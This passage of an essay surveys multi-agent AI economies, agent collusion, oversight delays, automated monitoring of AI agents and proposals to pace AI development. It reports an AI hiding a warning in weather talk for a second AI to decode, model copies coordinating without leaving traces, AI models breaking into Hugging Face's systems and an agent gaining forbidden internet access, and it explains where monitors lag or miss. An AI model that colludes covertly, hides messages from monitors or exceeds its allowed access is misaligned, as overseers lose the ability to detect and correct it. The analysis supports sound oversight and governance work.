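Miller and Drexler also argued that human society as a whole is the most intelligent system known. They measured intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. No individual could match the achievements of the computer industry, which is only a small part of society. A system can be intelligent in this sense without wanting anything itself, because its members supply the goals.

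Miller returned to this idea decades later with Duettmann and Peterson in Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*. They describe civilization as a network of requests. A customer asks a shop for bread, the shop asks a baker, and the baker asks a mill. Anyone can refuse, so accepted requests should normally leave both sides better off by their own standards. They see civilization as already a superintelligence that broadly serves human interests, and argue that AI should join it as many specialists, each making and answering requests, instead of replacing it with a single system.

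One argument for a world of many specialized agents is that it removes a reason for war. If a government believed that a rival was about to build an AI that could dominate the world, it would have a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. The danger exists even if such an AI is impossible, as long as people believe in it.

The arrangement depends on rules that keep any one participant from dominating. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson take the US Constitution as a model, because it gives officials only the power their jobs require and sets institutions to check one another. An agent would likewise get only the access it needs. A bookkeeping agent that can read invoices but not make payments can do only limited harm. Another safeguard is encryption that lets a program calculate with data it cannot read, so that specialists could combine what they know without giving it to a large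 company. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson acknowledge that this still requires far too much computation for wide use.

They also claim that nobody needs to worry about AI systems' goals as long as every interaction is voluntary and no participant dominates. This seems too strong, because agreeing to a deal protects only people who can judge it. An experiment with human traders by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrates the problem. The sellers knew which of two treatments each buyer needed, but the buyers did not, as when a driver takes a rattling car to a mechanic.

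*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reproduces results from markets in which all the traders were people. When sellers competed but had no reputations, and buyers could not verify what they received, the rate of undertreatment (giving the cheap treatment to a buyer who needs the expensive one) was 73%. With reputations and verification, the rate fell to 36% and the market's efficiency rose from 13% to 46%. A buyer dealing with a far more knowledgeable machine would need such protections even more, and they would probably still be incomplete.

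### Agents that read each other's code

People often fail to cooperate because they cannot be sure what the other side will do. *Comparative Ecology* describes two dealers who agree to swap goods by leaving bags in set places, and who will never meet or trade again. They are in the same trap as the two trading firms that both pay for a faster connection. Each dealer does better by leaving an empty bag, whatever the other does, so both go home with nothing when they could have traded.

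People usually escape this trap by dealing with each other repeatedly. In two computer tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. This strategy works only if there will be another round. Reputations and courts can help in a single exchange, but someone has to keep records or enforce the deal.

Programs can also show each other their code. The simplest rule is to leave a full bag only if the other program's code is identical. Two copies then cooperate even if they will never meet again, and a cheating program with different code gets an empty bag. However, the rule fails if the programs differ by a single character, even one that doesn't affect what they do.

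A more flexible rule is for a program to leave a full bag if it can prove that the other program will do the same. Each program's choice then depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this apparent circularity. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement.

If the statement "both programs leave full bags" had a proof, both programs would find it and leave full bags, making the statement true. The programs can prove this conditional from each other's code, so by Löb's theorem they can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, both find the proof and cooperate. A program that always leaves an empty bag gets nothing, because there is no proof that it will cooperate. Foresight Institute cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents of this general kind.

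Simpler promises can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In Foresight Institute's example, Alice's agent will send her share of a project once Bob contributes his, and Bob's agent will release his share once Alice's arrives. If the promises are taken literally, each agent waits for the other and neither share is sent, even though neither promise is broken. If the code is readable, Alice and Bob can notice this beforehand, and they could have a third program collect both shares and exchange them.

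The method is hard to apply to today's AI models because nobody can prove how a model with a trillion weights will respond to an offer. A company could instead let the model negotiate and have a short, readable program carry out the deal. The other side would also need to know that the program it read is the one running. Miller and Drexler's proposed sealed computers, which were meant to stop software theft and would erase their keys if opened, might help with that.

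Binding promises would not benefit everyone equally. Foresight Institute warns that AI agents might cooperate with each other better than people can, since people have no source code to show as proof that they will keep a promise. A person could still use a simple program to make a deal. Agents could also bind themselves to threats or price-fixing agreements as firmly as to fair exchanges.

### When a team beats a single agent

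The first careful studies of agent teams found that the teams often performed badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks, using models, such as GPT-4o, that are now very old. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. With six expert annotators, they sorted the causes into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

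That study shows how teams fail but not whether one agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same. In a centralized team, one agent assigned and checked the work. In a decentralized team, all the agents debated with one another. The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets.

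| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another can read a company's filings and a third can study its operations, and the lead agent can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps that depend on one another. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see, so it spent much of its budget on messages. Across all the tasks and team types, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results differed enormously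 between tasks.

The largest teams had only four agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about the overhead of connecting hundreds. Four agents need four links to a hub or six to one another, and Kim and colleagues found about the same coordination overhead for centralized teams (285%) and decentralized ones (263%). Teams that combined a lead agent with direct contact between the others had an overhead of 515%.

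In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, and 4.4-fold with a central checker, but these figures estimate the extra work that failures caused. Checking probably helps, but less than the larger figures suggest.

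In general, teams stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models would pass that mark on many of the same tests. Large teams still aren't obsolete, probably because people now give them much bigger jobs. A fixed computing budget is the right way to compare arrangements, but companies can also spend more, and one with a deadline may gladly pay ten times as much to finish in half the time.

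Agents built on stronger models still fail in ways that come from working in groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents trying to reach a consensus drifted toward the midpoint. Single cases can't show how common these failures are, but human committees fail in similar ways.

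A group can also fail when every member does its job well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail through incompetence from agents that competently pursue their own goals but together cause harm. For example, if each department's agent reserves a little extra warehouse space to be safe, the company may have no space left to reserve even though some of it is empty.

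### Trials of machine markets

Markets seemed likely to suit machines, because traders can do well in them without knowing much. *Markets and Computation* cites laboratory experiments with double auctions, in which buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their offers until a bid and an offer meet. The human participants knew nothing about one another's preferences and could communicate only by bidding and accepting, but prices still moved quickly to the level economic theory predicts. The researcher Spencer Star got similar results from programs that followed simple rules.

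*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that double auctions among language models ended further from the predicted outcome than auctions among people. This matters because the price determines who trades. Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $6, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $7. At a price of $6.50, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, and the total gain is $10. If erratic bidding leads all six to trade, the total gain is only $9, because the third seller spends $7 to produce an item that the third buyer values at $6.

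Other markets depend more on conversation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated one in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. When the search worked perfectly, the better models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit. Giving the agents more search results made the outcome worse, so a customer who uses an agent to compare hundreds of suppliers might get less than they expect.

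Some markets match people without prices, as when a city assigns students to schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents negotiating for themselves still needed a designed procedure to prevent market failure. They came closest to what the designer intended under strategy-proof rules, which give nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. These rules may work better because they require less reasoning from agents. The second-price auction that inspired Drexler and Miller's design is also strategy-proof.

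Results from simulated markets can depend heavily on the setup. In the market for treatments, without reputations or verification, human sellers earned an average of 2.36 points per period, and language models with no stated objective earned 2.04. In other versions of the simulation, the average ranged from a loss of 0.82 to a gain of 1.31. Agents that trade with real money, meet repeatedly and adapt to one another could behave differently.

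### Collusion

Software that rewards itself without doing useful work predates language models. *Comparative Ecology* describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s whose rules created and rated other rules. Highly rated rules got more processor time. One rule reached the top rating merely by listing itself as a creator of whatever the system rated highly. Miller and Drexler predicted that if a designer banned such self-reward, groups of rules would start rewarding one another.

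One proposal was to pay the rules in a currency that no rule could create. A group that only passed money among its members would then run out, because it could gain more only from outside. This would stop rules from profiting by rating one another highly, but it wouldn't stop price-fixing. If three programs agree to charge 90 cents for an analysis worth 60, their money comes from customers outside the group who have no other supplier.

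Price-fixing among language models may also be hard to recognize. Economists often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of price-fixing, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* points out that these models do not reliably reach competitive prices even without it, so a high price could result from poor trading.

Reading agents' messages may not reveal whether they are coordinating. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the hidden warning.

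Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without negotiating. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) had agents rank a set of goals and exchange their rankings once. When two agents wanted the same goal, each separately decided who should have it. Copies of one small Gemma 4 model agreed 96.6% of the time, and copies of another agreed 99.0% of the time. If agreement in one conflict doesn't affect the next, copies of the first model would agree in ten conflicts in a row about 71% of the time, and copies of the second about 90%.

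The experiment shows that these agents could coordinate without leaving much for an investigator to find. They were on the same team, so it is not evidence that they would collude against customers. If two competing shops let copies of the same model set their prices, the copies might settle on the same high price because they reason alike, without either shop having proposed anything to the other.

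### Copies and large players

Having several agents check the same work is also less effective when they are copies of one model. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. Three copies of one model may miss the same 10%, so the second and third add almost nothing. A company that wants independent checks may need models that different developers trained on different data, and even those can miss the same errors if their training data includes the same parts of the internet.

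*Comparative Ecology* warns that if every program had one vote, people would create vast numbers of programs just to vote. Reputation is also unreliable, because a program with a bad record can return under a new name. Miller and Drexler proposed trusting only programs with a good record, or new ones that post a deposit they would lose by cheating. The deposit makes copying programs expensive, but it also favors wealthy owners.

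The most serious problem with the vision of many specialists is that the specialists may not be separate participants. Foresight Institute acknowledges that voluntary cooperation could break down if one participant became so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger. Counting agents would not reveal this kind of concentration, because a million specialists with different names and tasks could all run on models from three companies, in data centers owned by five. If one of those companies changed its model's instructions or cut off service, hundreds of thousands of apparently independent agents could change their behavior on the same day.

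Encapsulation would not prevent this, since it protects programs from one another but not from the machine's owner. Miller and Drexler listed monopoly among the problems their market rules would leave unsolved, and suggested that the simplest approach might be to build such markets without safeguards and see what happened. That was sensible advice for experiments in which a program that went broke hurt nobody, but it is much riskier in an economy where people depend on the programs for their income.

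## Whether slow overseers can control fast processes

However well people design markets and rules for machines, someone has to notice problems and fix them in time. Controlling a process means observing it, deciding what to do, acting, and checking the result before deciding again. Someone adjusting a shower repeats this loop every few seconds. If the hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, an impatient bather keeps turning the tap, gets scalded, and then turns it back too far.

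Sandberg gives the example of a boat, which sways from side to side if the person steering it reacts too slowly. More effort would not help, because a delayed controller works from old data and keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections may already have removed.

### How delay makes corrections harmful

One equation is enough to show the effect:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, or how far the process is from its target, and x′ is how fast the error changes. The strength of the correction, k, is the share of the observed error the controller removes per unit of time. The delay, τ (tau), is the time between an error and the response to it.

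Suppose a warehouse has 100 boxes too many, and its manager corrects half of the reported surplus per day (k = 0.5). If the reports were up to date, the manager would cut orders by less and less as the surplus faded away. But the reports are four days old (τ = 4). For four days they show 100 boxes too many, so the manager removes 50 a day and ends up 100 boxes short. The shortage reaches 150 two days later, and the late response to it produces a surplus of more than 200 about a week after that, with each swing larger than the last.

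The error dies away only if

0 < kτ < π/2, or about 1.57.

The product kτ measures how much of the original error the manager corrects before seeing any result. In the warehouse it is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the manager removes twice the original error. A stronger correction overshoots further in the same time, so it tolerates less delay. If the manager corrected only a quarter of the surplus per day, kτ would be 1, and the warehouse would still swing to a shortage of 50 and then a surplus of about 24 before settling down.

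At the limit, the error swings in a steady wave, x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The correction is strongest just as the error passes through zero, and pushes the error equally far to the other side.

Machines that carry out corrections ten times faster make k ten times larger. If the reporting delay τ doesn't change, stock levels in a previously stable warehouse can start to oscillate. If the delay also falls to a tenth, kτ is unchanged and the warehouse remains stable.

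### Faults that grow by themselves

The equation assumes that an error stays the same size until somebody corrects it, but a computer virus or a bank run grows by itself. If a fault doubles every hour and people take eight hours to respond, it grows 256-fold. If it spreads six times faster, it doubles 48 times before they respond and grows about 280 trillion-fold.

No real fault could keep doubling indefinitely. A virus that began on one computer and doubled every 10 minutes would reach more than 4 billion computers after 32 doublings, in five hours and 20 minutes, and would soon run out of computers to infect. To limit its growth to 256-fold, people would have to respond within 80 minutes.

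Speed matters much less when errors only add up. A billing program that sends 100 wrong invoices an hour will send 800 in eight hours, and one that works six times faster will send 4,800. A company could still correct them all, though the work would be tedious. How fast an overseer needs to be therefore depends heavily on whether each failure causes more failures.

### Sandberg's two gaps

Sandberg distinguishes two kinds of speed gap. In a cybernetic gap, computation outpaces control, so a process changes before anyone can track and correct it. In an ethical gap, computation outpaces human deliberation, so machines act before people have worked out what they want.

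Empires struggled to control distant provinces long before computers. Suppose a rebelling province needs two months to raise an army and build defenses, but the capital needs three months to hear of the rebellion and send troops. The troops will arrive too late, and if this happens regularly, the empire cannot hold its provinces.

A missile's flight time limits how long leaders can deliberate. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which Sandberg thinks is just about enough time for a call between the two governments. The flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes about five minutes. Faster computers can detect a launch sooner, but leaders still have to decide whether it was an accident and whether to retaliate.

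*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the same difficulty by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, people would experience the century as if they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

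AI advisers could shorten some of this work, for example by summarizing evidence or comparing options. According to the paper, they might help significantly, but human brains and institutional schedules would probably remain a bottleneck. The paper also predicts uneven progress, so people would face more pressure in some fields than in others.

People also do not need to decide about every fast event. Sandberg points out that societies have layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions underneath laws, policies, social norms and fashions. A legislature that meets a few times a month can govern a market that trades in microseconds, provided its rules still fit what the traders do. Control fails when the faster layer changes in ways the slower one doesn't follow. Sandberg thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new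 financial instruments.

Slow overseers therefore have to keep up with changes in the kinds of things machines do, not with each action. That has usually been much easier. It gets harder if every new AI model brings new kinds of behavior and the models come out faster and faster.

### How speed can help the center

Fast computation can also give overseers more control. A system that used to oscillate can become stable once its controller is fast enough to follow it, a change Sandberg calls a cybernetic feedback shift. In Japan, for example, an early warning system detects earthquakes and stops trains before the waves arrive. This became possible only when detection, transmission and reaction together took less time than the waves took to reach the trains.

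If the warehouse manager got hourly reports, kτ would fall from 2 to about 0.02, and the manager could correct errors much more strongly without causing swings. Walmart's satellite link gave its headquarters a similar advantage. Governments also gain, because they can search for a person in real time instead of passing requests between offices.

The advantage depends on communication. If local computers become faster but messages do not, a province can organize its rebellion sooner, but the capital won't hear about it any earlier. Most long delays now come from organizations rather than distance, because a report has to wait for someone to read it and then for someone with authority to act.

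### Automatic stops

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices fall too far. In the United States, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts give slower human overseers time to catch up with the market, and triggering them requires no judgment about what shares are worth.

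To avoid false alarms and misses, the circuit breaker needs a signal that appears whenever there is serious trouble and at no other time. Sandberg thinks measuring the volume and value of trading makes sense, but these measures may not reveal a dangerous change in how different shares move together. People who trust the breaker may then feel safer than they are.

A circuit breaker can also affect the trading that triggers it. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading when stocks fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. As prices approached a threshold, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule.

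OpenAI's *Control Room* describes an automatic stop that the company has built for its own research. A central system tracks the jobs using OpenAI's models and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that each time a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

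If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A technical failure is therefore unlikely to let a dangerous job continue. But a failure in this one system can also halt the company's most advanced research, so the company has to accept some needless interruptions.

If a stop takes 35 seconds to take effect, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 3,500 more tokens, or about 2,600 words, in that time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a famous mathematics problem, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. At the same speed, that many agents would produce 35 million tokens before the stop took effect.

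However, the switch may be a small part of the delay. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research agent gained limited internet access that it should not have had. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. A 35-second switch would account for less than half a percent of that time, so deciding sooner would help far more than making the switch instant.

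### Rules set in advance

People can make part of a decision before they need it. When a fire alarm rings, nobody has to debate whether to leave the building. Sandberg similarly argues that if a rapid transition to much more capable AI left too little time for careful deliberation, people could still carry out plans they had prepared.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rule of this kind. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still investigating.

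The rule still relies on people to carry it out. If the alert on September 20 had this highest priority, the staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. An automatic pause after 30 minutes would remove that problem, but it would also stop valuable work whenever staff took longer than that to investigate a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes doing more of the thinking in advance. The company believes developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal because models behave in more complex ways as they become more capable.

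That difficulty applies to most rules set in advance. An airline's engineers know roughly how an aircraft will behave after another hundred flights, but training a model is meant to change what it can do. Developers who write a safety case before training have to predict those changes, and would need to revise the case as they learned more.

When no existing rule fits, people have to act without a policy, a situation Sandberg calls a policy vacuum. Rules that machines can apply quickly may also displace slower judgment. A benefits office can easily automate a check for missed deadlines, but not a decision about whether someone had a good excuse. If managers value speed, the deadline may come to matter more than the excuse, even though nobody decided that it should.

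### Machines that monitor machines

People cannot read everything that large groups of agents write. At 100 tokens a second each, 10,000 agents produce about 750,000 words every second. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to get through one second's output.

In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, the first detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. More serious concerns go to investigators that use more compute. The system uses about 20% as much compute as generating the output it monitors, so a company that ran its agents on 100,000 chips might need another 20,000 to monitor them, an expense that a competitor could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

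Monitoring in stages is useful because even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm people. If agents take 10 million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take more than 200 people working full time.

A second detector that filters out 99% of the false alarms would leave about 100, which three people could handle, but it would filter out some real alarms too. If each detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, people will see only about eight of the ten. The company can catch more by making the detectors more sensitive, but then it has to hire more people to check false alarms.

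A monitor can also identify a problem correctly but too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that monitoring runs separately from the agent's work, so an agent may complete an action before the monitor flags it. Stopping the agent then does not undo the action. It makes more sense for a company to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file, because making agents wait for approval every time would slow down everything they do.

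Monitoring is easier if a model's reasoning is readable. For example, a monitor is more likely to catch a model that writes out its intention to cheat than one that doesn't. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release. It has also proposed that developers agree on limits for how capable future models may become before adequate safeguards exist. The proposal's first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it does not set a threshold.

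Fast monitoring is of little use for processes it does not cover. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI did not yet monitor every training run in which models used tools. Its staff began treating the matter as a security incident on July 5, a day after an internal service that the models had misused became unstable and stopped. By September the company had expanded its monitoring, which detected the unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes. Because the two incidents differed, they cannot show how much the expansion improved detection.

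Automated monitors narrow the gap in control much more than the gap in deliberation. A monitor can report that an agent sent a customer's records to another company, but someone still has to decide when agents may share such records. People can often set that rule once and let the monitor apply it. They then have to check that the monitor applies it correctly, because they have delegated part of their authority to another machine. This check becomes more important if, as OpenAI expects, AI models soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

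### Authority to act locally

An empire can respond faster to a rebellion by giving its governors their own troops. Sandberg observes that societies and organizations tend to have fast subsystems at lower levels for this reason. On some assembly lines, any worker who sees a defect can stop production without asking a manager. The workers need to recognize real problems and to know that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.

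A governor with an army can also rebel. Anyone who has the authority to act before the center can respond can also use it to do harm in that time, so the center has to trust them or limit what they can do. A worker who can stop a production line but not change the product can do much less harm than a governor with troops.

Local decisions can also combine to cause failures that Sandberg calls emergent. Automatic switches in a power grid disconnect lines that carry too much current, which protects the equipment but moves the load to other lines. These may then overload and disconnect too. In August 2003, such a cascade helped cause a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

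In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Such evaluators should notice problems sooner than a regulator who depends on the company's reports. But if they can only report what they find, somebody else still has to decide to stop the work. Letting them stop it themselves would be faster, although a mistaken stop could be expensive.

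### Slowing the process down

Overseers can also close a speed gap by slowing the process. Sandberg doubts that governments can control the growth of technology in general, but thinks they can impose speed limits in particular areas. Batch auctions would impose one on stock trading, with little disadvantage to most investors. Delaying AI development has much greater disadvantages, because it postpones useful products and may let competitors catch up.

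OpenAI has paused some of its work twice since the Hugging Face incident. The first pause, announced in August, halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection.

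The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a short time to fix a particular problem, but not that a pause makes the next failure unlikely, since the September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced the first one. The pauses also depended on the company's own judgment. A company might be less willing to stop if it had no recent incident to explain or if a competitor was about to overtake it.

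In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would let governments slow development later, even if they had not yet agreed on when to do so.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He has also written that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on measures, such as transparency laws, that would help governments understand AI and react quickly later. He no longer considers these enough.

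### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models that then do the same. An introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls this the biggest question in the debate over pacing. Each generation of models can shorten the time until the next and so leave people less time to find its flaws.

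Under the proposed law, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

The table shows how many generations a company could build in a year, assuming work on each new model cannot begin until the wait is over. It uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range.

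| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 days | 18 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 4.6 |

A fixed wait matters most when development is fast. With a 75-day wait, a company could not complete five generations in a year, however quickly its machines worked. Amdahl's law usually describes an unwanted limit, but this rule adds a slow step deliberately. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because people and older models could work on the next model during the wait. The rule would also have to define how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies.

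How long to wait depends partly on the dangers that continue during the wait. Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between a state risk, which people face while they remain in a situation, and a transition risk, which they face when they leave it. Waiting longer gives people more time to prepare, which can reduce a transition risk, but it also increases their exposure to a state risk.

Suppose the present situation carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and moving to much more capable AI carries a one-time risk of 10%. If two years of preparation reduce the one-time risk to 6%, waiting lowers the total risk from 10% to about 8%. If another two years reduce it only to 5%, the total rises to about 9%. On these invented figures, waiting two years is better than not waiting or waiting four. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree on the method can still disagree widely about how long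 to wait.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes companies can build it safely if they have enough time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If researchers don't know how to make much stronger models safe, 75 days may be enough to discover a problem but not to solve it.

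### Who sets the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term refers to companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The objection better fits the plan's audits and risk assessments, which could burden a small developer more than Anthropic unless the law exempted small developers. A wait that applies only to the strongest models would mainly slow the companies that have them.

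Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the industry regulating itself, not to slowing down. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about the company's earlier call for a way to pause AI development, which came days after it confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic's interests do not make its argument wrong, but they are a good reason for someone outside the industry to decide how long companies must wait and to check that they do.

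A company that waits alone may lose its place to one that does not. Two 75-day waits would more than erase the four-month lead of closed models over open ones if the developers of open models kept their pace. Those developers might also slow down, since some of them rely on distilling stronger models.

OpenAI says it will advocate for countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments learn of an incident sooner, but a shared limit on the pace of development would also require each to verify that the other's developers were complying.

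## What people keep when their knowledge is no longer scarce

When employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the companies had a practical reason to listen because they still needed those employees. Most people's leverage works similarly. A firm bargains with its workers because it would lose something if they left, and a government makes concessions to citizens partly because it needs their taxes and cooperation. If machines come to hold what people know, people could lose that leverage without anyone planning it.

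### What a worker can ask for

Suppose an engineer's work is worth $100,000 a year to her firm, and she could earn $60,000 elsewhere. Both sides are better off with any salary between those figures than if she leaves, and if they split the difference, she gets $80,000. Then the firm trains a model on her old reports and runs it for $10,000 a year. Losing her would now cost the firm only $10,000 a year, so it won't pay her more than that. If other firms can buy a similar model, the $60,000 job disappears too.

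A model that does only nine of her ten tasks could have the opposite effect. If the tasks take equal time, she can now do the tenth for ten times as many projects. By the logic of Amdahl's law, the work that still needs a person limits how much faster the whole project can go, so firms may pay well for it.

Wages could rise for years and then fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simplified model in which wages grow as automation spreads but collapse before it is complete. This can happen partly because displaced workers compete for the few tasks left. Good wages today are therefore weak evidence that people's bargaining position is safe.

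Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to replace most labor would also make money more powerful. Investors now struggle to turn money into good work because talent is rare, hard to recognize and often attached to goals other than pay. These limits would not apply to a program that anyone with enough chips could copy. A venture capital fund might run hundreds of startups itself instead of looking for founders, and people without capital would find it much harder to rise.

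New firms multiplied after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can do many of the tasks, and Drago and Laine agree that AI has so far made it easier to start a company. Their argument is about future systems that no longer need a founder to direct them.

### What a government needs from its people

States have historically needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, since an educated workforce produces more and a conscript army fights better if its soldiers support the state. They add that investment in education under autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

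Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The security forces did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Machines that obeyed every order would have removed one of the government's main uncertainties, which was whether its forces would fire if told to.

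Watching a population also used to take many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, or about one for every 180 people, not counting informers. Software that reads messages and matches faces could do much of that work with a far smaller staff.

Sandberg connects this to what the political scientist James Scott called legibility, which is how easily a state can see and record what people do. Faster computers make people more legible, as do better software, more data and more sensors. If these four factors multiply one another, doubling each would increase a state's capacity for surveillance 16-fold. Sandberg observes that institutional oversight has hardly kept up.

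Legibility has benefits too, such as finding tax evaders or getting aid quickly to people who qualify. The danger is greatest where citizens cannot remove a government that can watch them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that AI could make despots harder to overthrow and so reduce their need to satisfy either the elite or the public.

### The example of oil states

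Some governments already get much of their money from rents on a resource such as oil, without needing a productive population. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine expect a similar problem with AI, which they call the intelligence curse. If governments and companies earn their money from AI, they lose the financial incentive to invest in people.

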